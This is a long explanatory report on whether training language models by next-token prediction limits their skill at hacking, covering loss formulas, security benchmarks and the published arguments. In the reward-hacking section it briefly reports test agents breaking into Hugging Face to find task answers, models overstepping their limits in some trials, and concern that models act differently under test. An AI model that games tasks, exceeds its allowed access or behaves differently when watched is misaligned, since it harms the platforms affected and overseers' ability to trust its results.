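# Next-token prediction and task goals such as hacking: does the mismatch limit language models?

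## What next-token prediction trains and what hacking requires

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by next-token prediction. The model processes a very large body of text and learns to assign high probability to whatever comes next at each point. This procedure doesn't measure whether the model can complete a task. Training on a security manual, for example, rewards the model for predicting the manual's text, whether or not the model could break into a computer. Some people conclude that this kind of training limits what language models can do at tasks judged by their results, such as hacking, where an attempt either gains access or fails. Others answer that predicting text well already requires the skill behind the text, or that later training on success makes up for the mismatch. Weighing these positions requires an exact statement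 of what each kind of training measures, and some vocabulary from computer security.

### Predicting a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

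p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The rule is exact for any distribution over sequences, so working one token at a time does not restrict what a model can represent in principle. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make this point in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, but they doubt that training always finds the right predictor.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

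L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here T is the number of tokens and x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. Take a text of three tokens, "access", "denied" and a full stop, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| True next token | What the model has before it | Probability it gives | −log p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| access | start marker only | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| denied | access | 0.50 | 0.69 |
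| . | access denied | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The probability of the whole text is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.04. The last column adds up to 3.22, and dividing by three gives L = 1.07. If training raises the probability of "denied" from 0.50 to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.88 and the probability of the text rises to 0.072. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that without the start marker, the first token would have no context and the model would never learn to predict it. The loss depends on the file containing those words, and it would be the same if no system had ever denied anyone access.

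In the last row, the model was given the true words "access denied", even though it might have continued "access" with "granted". Training each prediction on the true preceding text, and not on the model's own earlier output, is called teacher forcing. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for current language models, both in pretraining and later. Teacher forcing also lets the computer score all positions at once, because the file already holds every preceding token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows this in the code of nanoGPT, a small implementation of a language model, where the "correct answers" are the input text shifted by one token.

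A model in use has no such file. It produces a token, adds it to the sequence, and predicts the next token from text it has partly written.

### Scoring a result

For a task such as hacking, the quantity of interest is the task objective, the expected rate of success:

J = E[R]

R is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E stands for the average over attempts. If a model gets into a test system in three attempts out of ten, the estimate of J for that system is 0.3. Some tests give partial credit, so R can also be between 0 and 1, but J is still the average of R.

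*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) compares two losses that differ in much the same way as next-token prediction and hacking. The training loss counts wrong next tokens when the model is given the true preceding text. The end-to-end loss checks only the final token after the model runs on its own output, and treats everything in between as auxiliary computation. Hacking is one step further from text prediction because there is usually no reference answer to compare with, so success depends on how the target computer responds.

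The prediction loss scores the model's predictions of a document that somebody else wrote, whereas J scores what the model itself does, including whether it recovers from its own mistakes. The loss grades 1,000 predictions in a 1,000-token document, and it uses the same formula for a decisive character in a command as for a comma in the commentary around it. J gives a 1,000-token attempt a single number, with no indication of which tokens were responsible. J is therefore a much sparser signal to learn from, but it matches what an attacker or a security tester wants much more closely. Because of these differences, the two measures can rank models differently.

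Next-token prediction and hacking also differ in where feedback comes from. Training text is fixed, so it stays the same after a wrong guess. When a model is hacking a running system, the system can return an error or behave in an undocumented way, and a sensible next step depends on that response. Testers of hacking ability therefore run the model as an agent, with software that lets it use tools, read the results and continue towards a goal.

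### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in a broad body of text and code, and the result is called a base model, or pretrained-only model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, including source code and technical documentation. Some of the text is synthetic, and OpenAI lists its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources, so some of the documents a model learns to predict were written by other models.

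Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on chosen examples of prompts and good responses. The objective is still next-token prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the formulas for pretraining and fine-tuning, and both sum the log-probabilities of the true next tokens. Fine-tuning only adds a prompt as a condition and counts the tokens of the response. If a developer fine-tuned a model on records of successful break-ins, success would influence training through the choice of records, but the loss would still measure how well the model predicted their text.

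Reinforcement learning changes the quantity being optimised. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what people prefer, often through a second model that predicts their judgement. This is useful for tone and helpfulness, but a person can prefer an answer that doesn't work. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, which much of the literature calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the result supplies the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the aim as maximising the expected verifiable reward of the model's own attempts, which is J. It also notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip the preference stage.

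The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers fine-tuned two versions of Mellum 2 on examples and then trained each with reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning, they used only prompts whose answers a program could check unambiguously because, they said, a separate model of human preferences would have added noise to the training signal.

Every leading model of 2026 has undergone pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and outcome-based reinforcement learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining followed by such post-training as the way developers build general-purpose systems. It finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company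 uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Companies disclose far less about the proportions of these stages, so outsiders usually cannot tell how much each one contributed to a particular skill. But the phrase "trained only to predict the next token" describes only the pretraining stage, so an argument about the limits of that stage might be sound for a base model and still fail for the finished system that people use.

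### What counts as a successful hack

In this report, hacking means finding and using weaknesses in computer systems. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is input or code that uses it. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the software's provider. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one of Anthropic's models, warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both, but a model can improve greatly at one without improving as much at the other.

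Testers measure these skills mainly in two settings. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the participant must get past some defence to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. A simulated network range, or cyber range, is a larger exercise in which the participant must work through several machines and weaknesses in sequence on an imitation network. One range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours by the institute's estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The two settings can overlap. OpenAI describes an AISI exercise in which agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve one final flag.

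Success in such tests is usually easy for a machine to check, however hard it is to achieve. The tester plants a secret that the participant can realistically obtain only by breaking in, and a program compares the string that comes back with the one that went in. There is no need to judge style or to follow the reasoning. An essay or a business plan offers nothing comparable. The tests that Epoch AI compiled use several versions of this idea:

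| Test | What counts as success | Reported measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI capture-the-flag suites | The agent retrieves the hidden flag | pass@1 |
| CyberGym, 1,507 past vulnerabilities | The program crashes, and a patched version does not | pass@1 |
| ExploitGym, 898 vulnerabilities | The agent obtains a secret string, and a language model judges that it used the assigned weakness | pass@1 |
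| SCONE-Bench, 405 blockchain programs | The agent exploits the program in simulation | pass@8 |
| OpenAI capture-the-flag set | The agent retrieves the hidden flag | pass@12 |
| OpenAI cyber ranges, 15 scenarios | The agent reaches the objective of the scenario | pass@16 |

These checks have gaps. ExploitGym needs a language model as a judge because the secret string proves that the agent got in, but not how. CyberGym may understate what models can do. Its instructions don't make it very clear that the agent must use the assigned vulnerability, and a crash through another weakness gets no credit because it would normally occur on the patched version too. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached the highest possible score, even though that score is below 100%. Discovery is harder to grade than exploitation because a reported weakness may be a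 false alarm. A working exploit is one good way to show that the weakness is real.

The last column of the table matters when comparing scores. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 on every problem in a set, pass@1 is 10% and pass@16 is about 81%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, so which of the two models scores higher depends on k. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which in hacking is often evident from the target system.

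### Reward hacking, capability and propensity

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. It need not involve breaking into anything. A program can pass its tests, for example, because the person or model that wrote it put the expected answers in the code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* covers both reward hacking and hacking in the ordinary sense. It reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber for security work, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and that OpenAI says it has tried to reduce the model's tendency towards reward hacking. Ordinary hacking can also be a means of reward hacking. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into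 Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to the task they had been set.

A success rate can also understate a model's ability when the model declines to try, because the formula for J counts both a refusal and a failure as 0. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has so far focused on capability.

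Refusals can make a model look much worse at hacking than it is. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of an internal set of sensitive security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Yet OpenAI rated both models "High" in cybersecurity capability, and Sol did better on some of the tests, including one of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI also trained the Cyber model to improve at certain security tasks, so the comparison does not isolate willingness, but extra skill alone cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

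Propensity also covers what a model does beyond its instructions. The Insider reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and overstepped its limits in under 1% of trials, down from about 5%. The newer model was better at exploiting weaknesses and less inclined to overstep its limits in doing so, at least under test conditions. OpenAI remains concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

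## The argument that the loss cannot aim at successful hacking

Because the prediction loss and the task objective measure different things, some people conclude that a model can't become a very good hacker by learning to predict text. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The prediction loss scores how closely a model's predictions match existing text.
2. The success of a hack does not appear in that loss.
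3. Training improves only what its loss rewards.
4. So any hacking skill that comes from next-token prediction is at best a by-product.
5. So that skill is limited.

This numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. Writers on AI and security have published parts of it, usually in passing, and several of them accept the early steps but not the last.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the loss and can be checked against its formula, which has a term for every token but none for the result of a hacking attempt. However, the training text can still contain information about which attempts succeed. People who publish accounts of security competitions mostly describe what worked, so a model that predicts these accounts well gives high probability to approaches that worked. Premise 2 also does not apply to outcome-based reinforcement learning on hacking tasks.

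Premise 3 is the first claim that the formula doesn't establish. It is a general claim about training, and step 4 follows if it is true. Step 5 needs a further assumption, because a by-product can be very good.

The word "limited" can also mean two things here. The weak conclusion is that next-token prediction is an inefficient and unreliable way to produce hacking skill. On this view, a model needs more text and computing power to reach a given success rate than it would if training rewarded success directly, and its skill has gaps that fluent writing can hide. The strong conclusion is that models trained by next-token prediction can't exceed a certain success rate, however large they are and however much text they learn from.

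A model that hacks badly is consistent with both conclusions, but it doesn't prove that there is a ceiling, since a larger model might do better. A model that hacks well after pretraining alone would be evidence against a low ceiling. The weak conclusion could still be true in that case, because training on success might have produced the same skill with much less computing power.

### Versions of the argument in print

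The security company ZeroPath comes close to the weak conclusion when it calls next-word prediction "a relatively inefficient way to learn the capabilities people actually care about" on its blog. Its examples are science and coding, not hacking. In the same passage, ZeroPath says that pretraining on enough data teaches models to reason, so the passage doesn't support the claim that next-word prediction puts a ceiling on what models can learn.

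Others have drawn optimistic conclusions from similar premises. The National Academies' *Large Language Models and Cybersecurity* (2024) summarises a 2023 workshop at which Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University compared impressive demonstrations with systematic tests. In more than 2,000 scenarios, models repaired about 20% of vulnerabilities. They answered 53% of true-or-false questions about flawed programs correctly, barely better than guessing. Dolan-Gavitt said that nobody had trained these models specifically for security tasks, which he took as a reason to expect better results later. He added that fine-tuning on security data was becoming cheaper and easier. If he meant fine-tuning on examples, the improvement he expected would require different training text but no change to the loss.

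At the same workshop, Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits warned against reading too much into test scores. A model might do well on the Law School Admission Test because of its training data and still be unable to do a lawyer's job. This mismatch between the test and the job would remain even if training rewarded the test score directly. Guido's company was nonetheless already using language models, with careful prompting, to identify bugs and help with other parts of security work.

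Two years earlier, in *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3*, Jennifer Fernick (2021) had asked whether such models could generate exploits. She answered "we don't know" and had no working demonstration, but she gave reasons to think it possible. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could write working code in several programming languages. Its training text included Wikipedia, whose articles describe known classes of vulnerability, often with sample code. GPT-3 also seemed able to connect ideas expressed in English with code, and to combine features in ways it was unlikely to have seen before. Fernick's reasons concern what the text contained and what the model had learned to do with it, whereas the numbered argument is based on the form of the loss. If she was right about the text, it matters less that the formula doesn't mention success.

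*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, accepts something very like step 4 but draws the opposite conclusion. It observes that the capabilities of models trained on unlabelled text are "often discovered rather than explicitly designed by their creators", and infers that further uses and risks will probably keep emerging, some after a model's release. A later Atlantic Council brief, *AI in Cyber and Software Security* (2024), repeats the point about discovery. It judges autonomous cyber defence to be probably beyond the models of its time, and mentions a proposal for "cyber gyms" in which agents would learn such tasks by trial and error, which would put success into the training signal.

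None of these passages sets a limit on what next-token prediction can produce. One argument for a limit is based on imitation. Suppose a body of text records many attempts to hack similar systems, 30% of them succeed, and a model predicts this text perfectly. If the model then makes its own attempts under the same conditions, about 30% will succeed, because it reproduces the text's mix of good and bad attempts. Its loss is already as low as it can go, so more training of the same kind won't raise the success rate.

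This argument's weakness is that the mixture depends on the prompt. Work that follows signs of an expert author is better than average, so a good predictor has to produce better work after those signs. Fernick cites an experiment in which readers preferred GPT-3's stories when the prompt asked for "a prize-winning short story" instead of "a short story". The average quality of the training text is therefore not a ceiling. The quality of the best work is a more plausible one, although many people reply that predicting expert work requires some of the expert's skill, which a model could then apply to new problems.

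### What models could do in 2023

Hamin and Scott's findings are now history, but they show what the argument looked like when the evidence was most favourable to it. They divided a cyberattack into phases, following MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. For each phase they reviewed the research on whether language models and other generative AI, such as systems for faking voices and video, could help an attacker. Hamin and Scott summarised the answers as follows:

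| Phase | Could current systems make skilled attackers better? | Could they bring in unskilled attackers or let them do more? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information about a target | Maybe | Yes |
| Deceiving people into giving access | Yes | Yes |
| Discovering vulnerabilities | No, but likely to improve | No |
| Extending access within a system | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
| Achieving the aim, such as stealing data | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
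| Evading defences | No, but likely to improve | No |

The systems helped most with producing things for people to read, hear or watch, and least with producing things that had to work on a computer. This is roughly what the numbered argument predicts. But even with text, the Atlantic Council report cites two studies in which deceptive emails written by language models got fewer clicks than emails written by people skilled at writing them.

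The results on vulnerabilities were much worse. OpenAI found in 2021 that Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, did worse than even rudimentary tools for scanning software. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 was not significantly better at spotting vulnerabilities in Java code than a program that guessed according to how common each kind was. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits for the vulnerabilities it had identified.

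Hamin and Scott found no evidence yet that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help. They relied partly on a test of 27 models running as agents on ordinary computer tasks, in which the best model, GPT-4, succeeded on 42% of command-line tasks and 29% of web-browsing tasks. They thought such rates might be good enough for gathering information, where failure matters little, but too low for a whole attack. For example, an agent with a 42% chance of success at each of five phases would complete all five about 1.3% of the time, assuming the phases were independent and it could not retry.

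Hamin and Scott blamed the failures of 2023 on unreliability and inaccuracy, and they didn't trace either to the prediction loss. They also expected models to improve, and GPT-6 Cyber's results on ExploitGym show that by 2026 they had. The earlier failures therefore cannot have reflected a limit on language models as a whole, though they could still have reflected a limit on next-token prediction alone, because the newer models have had far more training on success.

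The Atlantic Council report also describes a small experiment from June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on online hacking games, using either ChatGPT or web search. ChatGPT quickly supplied simple commands but often misled them on harder levels. In one case it offered a reversed version of a 30-character string with 25 of the characters in the right place, but the answer was useless for solving the puzzle. The mistake was easy to miss because the beginning and end were correct. One participant lost more than an hour to a wrong value of this kind.

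### Three models and one solution

A made-up example shows how much resembling a text can differ from succeeding at a task. Suppose a task has a 1,000-token solution and a file contains one copy of it. At 800 places, only the token in the file will work. At the other 200, two wordings work equally well, such as two synonyms in a comment, and the file contains one of them.

Model A gives a probability of 0.999 to every token in the file. Model B is certain of every token except one, a decisive token to which it gives only 0.01. Model C is certain of the 800 fixed tokens but hesitates evenly at the other 200 places, with a probability of 0.5 for each wording. The losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

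| Model | Total loss | Loss per token | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 × −ln 0.999 = 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37% |
| B | −ln 0.01 = 4.6 | 0.005 | 1% |
| C | 200 × −ln 0.5 = 139 | 0.139 | 100% |

Model C has by far the worst loss, but it is the only one that always succeeds. Its loss is high because it can't predict which wording the file contains, but the task doesn't depend on the wording.

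The figures assume that each model writes its solution by sampling from its own probabilities, gets one attempt and can't correct itself. They also assume that A's or B's solution fails whenever it departs from the file, that C's choices at the 200 places don't affect one another, and that every combination of those choices works. Some of these assumptions don't hold in real hacking, most obviously because an agent can read an error message and try again.

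However, a low enough total loss on a working solution does guarantee frequent success. A model's chance of reproducing that solution exactly is e^(−total loss), and its success rate can't be lower than that. For A and B, only an exact copy of the file counts as success, so this chance is the success rate and the loss ranks the two correctly. A high loss doesn't rule out frequent success. C has about a 6 in 10⁶¹ chance of reproducing the file, but it always succeeds because it always writes one of the 2²⁰⁰ texts that would work. The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. To guarantee a success rate of at least 90%, the total loss on all 1,000 tokens would have to be below about 0.105 nats, which is impossible if there is any real freedom of wording.

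C's bad result also comes from scoring it on a single file. If the training text instead contained many copies of the solution, with each wording appearing in a random half of them, C's 139 nats would be the lowest average loss that any model could reach. The text would differ from A's prediction about 100 times per copy, adding at least 6.9 nats to its loss each time, so A's average loss would be above 690 nats. With enough varied text, the prediction loss would therefore favour C.

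A fourth model shows a problem that more text doesn't remove. Model D is uncertain at 200 places, as C is, and like B it gives the decisive token a probability of only 0.01. Its total loss is 143 nats, about 3% more than C's, yet it succeeds only 1% of the time, while C always succeeds. Someone who compared only their average losses could easily conclude that the two models are almost equally good at the task.

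This supports the weak conclusion, at least for reliability. It doesn't support a ceiling, because D's loss would fall if D learned the decisive token. D's loss on that token is 4.6 nats, the highest in the file, so training corrects it more strongly than any single choice of wording. But the correction isn't proportional to the token's importance, because success depends entirely on that token.

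The example also doesn't show that models like B, C and D exist in practice. Their probabilities are made up and were set separately for each token. A real model uses the same parameters for every token, so training tends to improve its handling of wording, syntax and decisive steps together. Finding out how closely loss and success are related in real models requires measuring both.

### What training rewards and what it produces

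Premise 3, that training improves only what its loss rewards, confuses the property that a process selects for with everything that its result can do. Pretraining selects for low prediction loss, which means that it keeps the changes that lower this loss. The resulting model contains whatever internal machinery helped to do so, and that machinery may be useful for much else. The premise is therefore true if it means that only the loss drives the changes, but false if it means that only the loss improves. The argument needs the second meaning to show that the model's abilities have a ceiling.

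Language models have learned skills through next-token prediction that nobody specifically trained them for. At the National Academies workshop, Caiming Xiong of Salesforce listed translation, knowledge of the world and mathematics among the things models do through word prediction. Programming is closer to hacking, and OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, though they hadn't explicitly trained it to write code.

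Later results give less support to the idea that such skills arise as by-products. As Fernick recounts, general GPT models did poorly on a set of 164 programming problems. Codex, which had further training on public code, solved 28.8% of them, and a version trained further on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7%. The objective was still next-token prediction, so better-chosen text achieved much of what premise 3 suggests would require a different loss. But the general models' poor results are what one would expect from the weak conclusion, and part of the later gain came from choosing functions that were correct.

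The usual analogy for unselected abilities is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. None of them did so by breaking into computers, yet some of their descendants can. This is a good answer to premise 3 in its second meaning, but it proves only that a process can produce an ability it never selected for. Only one of the millions of species that evolution has produced writes software, so the analogy gives no reason to expect any particular ability from any particular process.

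The analogy with evolution is also weak because natural selection depends on what happens to organisms when they act in the world, which makes it more like the task objective than the prediction loss. Nobody is born able to hack, either. People learn it from other people's writing and by trying things on computers that respond. If evolution corresponds to pretraining, a good part of that learning corresponds to post-training, and the analogy then suggests that hacking takes practice with feedback. Language models do have one advantage, since their training text is full of code and writing about flaws in code, whereas early humans' surroundings held no trace of computers.

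### "Just a next-token predictor"

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued over a related question, whether a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that such a model does next-token prediction. Shanahan finds it remarkable that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before. He accepts the description in premise 1 but rejects anything like the strong conclusion, at least for reasoning.

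Grzankowski and colleagues, who are philosophers, object to calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor. They think the word matters in practice, because people who regard a system this way will find it hard to see how it could be dangerous. At a lower level, a model only does arithmetic on arrays of numbers, but nobody calls it just a number cruncher, because training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. By the same reasoning, they argue, later training in answering questions and giving advice makes it more than a token predictor.

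Two household products illustrate the point. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, its makers added colours and moulds, so it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers don't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose, so on this account it is still just a water displacer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to Play-Doh because the models are post-trained.

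A pretrained-only model has had no such training, so by this standard it belongs with WD-40. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that WD-40 is good at lubricating. A thing's abilities don't depend on the history of its design, which determines only what the thing is for, in their sense. Step 5 leaves out the possibility of a by-product that works, such as WD-40's lubrication.

Their other argument is that token prediction alone can't explain what a model knows. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, yet the first knows about pitchers of the 1970s and not about whisking eggs. They compare the "just" view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection and, in their judgement, misses the organisation of genomes and organisms. In the same way, an account of how a model assembles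 text one token at a time misses the structure the model has learned among tokens.

This is a good reason to describe models at more than one level, but the comparison with biology has a flaw that matters for hacking. Grzankowski and colleagues liken natural selection to reinforcement learning, and they write of reinforcement learning "targeted on next token prediction". But in pretraining the model makes no attempts that could succeed or fail, so the comparison leaves out the difference that the numbered argument depends on.

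Part of the dispute comes from the label "next-token predictor", which can describe either how a model produces its output, one token at a time from a set of probabilities, or what training optimised. Shanahan's engineering fact is about the output, and premises 1 to 3 are about the training. If developers rewarded a model for thousands of successful break-ins on practice systems, it would still produce its output one token at a time, but premise 2 would no longer be true of its training.

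## Why predicting text can require the skills behind it

The main reply to the numbered argument is based on how text is produced. People write security advisories after they have found vulnerabilities, and programs print error messages after they have run. To predict such text perfectly, a model would have to anticipate what the researcher found or what the program did. On this view, step 4 is true but does not show that the mismatch limits language models, because very good prediction requires hacking skill even though that skill may be only a by-product of next-token prediction.

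### Predictors and imitators

The best-known statement of the reply is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Some people had argued that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Yudkowsky answered that predicting what somebody will write can take more intelligence than writing it.

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses hashes. A hash function turns any text, called the plaintext, into a short string of fixed length. Computing the hash is quick, but with a good function nobody has a practical way to recover a long, random plaintext from its hash. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. Whoever made the page started with the plaintexts and ran a simple program. A model predicting the page from left to right has only the hash when it reaches the plaintext, so it would have to invert the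 hash to predict the plaintext reliably. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with large numbers followed by their two prime factors, since multiplying primes is easy and recovering them is hard.

Yudkowsky's other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, and a news story can depend on events that no human could have foreseen. Writers may spend days on a passage, while the model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about that person, even though making the mistake takes no effort. A model that could do this might reproduce the mistake when imitating that person without being equally error-prone itself. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described learning to predict text as learning to predict "the causal processes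 of which the text is a shadow".

In security text, the skill that prediction calls for depends heavily on the order in which things appear:

| What comes first | What the model must predict | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code of a program | A report of its flaw | Finding the vulnerability |
| A command in a terminal log | The computer's response | Knowing how the program behaves |
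| A competition challenge | The solution | Solving the challenge |
| A report of a flaw | The code that contains it | Recognising a flaw that the text has already described |

Yudkowsky ended his essay by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected. One pointed out that human brains also predict what their senses will register, and that doing so perfectly would be unlimited in difficulty too. Comparing the two tasks requires saying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky agreed that a comparison in the abstract would be false and said he had meant only to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't lead beyond human ability. Another reader put this narrower point in terms of training, saying that when a model reaches roughly human ability, further improvement still lowers its prediction loss.

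### What the loss rewards and what training can reach

The hash example also shows the weakness of the reply. Suppose each plaintext consists of 20 random lower-case letters, which allows about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Training strongly rewards the ability to invert the hash, because a model without it incurs an average loss of at least 20 × ln 26 ≈ 65 nats on each new plaintext, while a model with it incurs almost none.

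Training still wouldn't teach a model to invert a good hash function. Training makes many small changes to the model, each of which lowers the loss a little. A good hash function gives similar plaintexts unrelated hashes, so being nearly able to invert it doesn't lower the loss, and the loss can't fall gradually from 65 nats to zero. The model could memorise the pairs of hashes and plaintexts in its training text, but that wouldn't help with a new hash.

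Yudkowsky conceded that GPT models obviously wouldn't learn to factor large numbers, so their inability to do so doesn't refute his argument, but it does limit what follows from it. One critic in the discussion complained that very hard prediction problems are interesting only if models can plausibly get that good at prediction, and the examples don't establish that they can. Another reader compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing difficult. All real language models are also imperfect predictors, so finding out what they have learned requires examining the models themselves.

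Most security skills are easier to learn gradually than hash inversion is. A model that merely associates certain function calls with certain kinds of flaw will predict bug reports slightly better than one that doesn't. Following a value through a few lines of code helps more, and following it through several files helps even more. Each partial skill lowers the loss, so training can build the full skill in steps. Breaking well-made encryption is the exception, but human hackers usually can't do that either, so they look for mistakes in how people used it.

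Rarity is a more general obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that one token in a million depends on the ability to find vulnerabilities, and that a model without this ability loses an extra 5 nats on each such token. Acquiring the skill would lower the average loss by 0.000005 nats. If commas make up one token in 20, predicting each comma better by 0.0001 nats would lower it by the same amount. A model with limited capacity will probably improve at common things first. But a training text of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 million of the rare tokens, which may be plenty for a model large enough to make use of them. This example suggests the weak conclusion, that learning a rare skill by prediction takes a large model and a lot of text, but it doesn't show that rarity limits how good the model can become at the skill.

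A model may also not need to predict the answer in one step. One reader of the essay asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. In the first case, a model would have to find a program's flaw before predicting the line of an advisory that names it. In the second, it would write out the steps a researcher would write, and find the flaw because those steps work. The reader thought copying people's written steps was generally the more useful way to apply such models. It's also much easier to learn, provided people have written the steps down.

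### Hacking as the manipulation of symbols

Cho (2026), in *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, takes a more formal route to an optimistic view. He argues that any hacking task on a digital system reduces to manipulating symbols, which is what language models do. The argument has five steps:

1. The target is a state machine. It has a set of possible states, and each input string moves it to a new state and produces an output string.
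2. The attacker follows a policy π, a procedure that takes the history h of the interaction so far and returns the next input, π(h).
3. All inputs and outputs are strings, so anyone can write a finite interaction as one long string, with markers between the parts, and split it into tokens.
4. If a computer could carry out the policy, the policy has a finite description, such as a program.
5. There is therefore a language model, with suitable parameters θ, that gives the attacker's next input a probability close to 1: P_θ(π(h) | h) ≈ 1.

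Steps 1 to 4 are standard computer science. They rebut the claim that hacking involves something a text-handling system can't represent, at least where the target is digital. Cho's model leaves out physical processes and human psychology, although attackers use both.

Cho calls the fifth step "Strategy Learnability", but the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. It doesn't show that training would find them, or how much text that would take. A model large enough to store a table of every history up to some length, with the right input for each, would satisfy the claim without learning anything general. The proof sketch refers to the limit of sufficient data, capacity and training.

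Cho's argument establishes little about what a model can learn from text, as hash inversion shows. A program can invert a hash by trying every possible plaintext until one matches. The program takes a string and returns a string, so it meets the conditions of Cho's argument, and some enormous language model could approximate it for plaintexts of a given length. This doesn't imply that a model can learn to invert hashes from web pages that list them.

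The argument also takes the successful policy π as given. When a system has a weakness that nobody knows about, finding π is the hard part. Cho suggests that a model could learn from a large enough collection of recorded interactions between attackers and targets. That may well be right, but such a collection would differ from the text that people have published, and prediction alone would teach the model to attack as the recorded attackers did. Cho doesn't claim that current models are sufficient for autonomous hacking. He also notes that many questions about what a program will do are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case.

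### What security text leaves out

Even when people have written about the right skill, they have usually recorded only part of it. Suppose a researcher spends three days on a program, tries 40 approaches, and publishes two pages about the one that worked. The researcher will mostly have left out the error messages, the wrong ideas, and the reasons for giving them up.

This makes perfect prediction harder than the original work. The researcher could test each idea on the program, but the model has to predict the successful approach straight away. So if the question is what a perfect predictor could do, Yudkowsky's reply applies especially well to such text.

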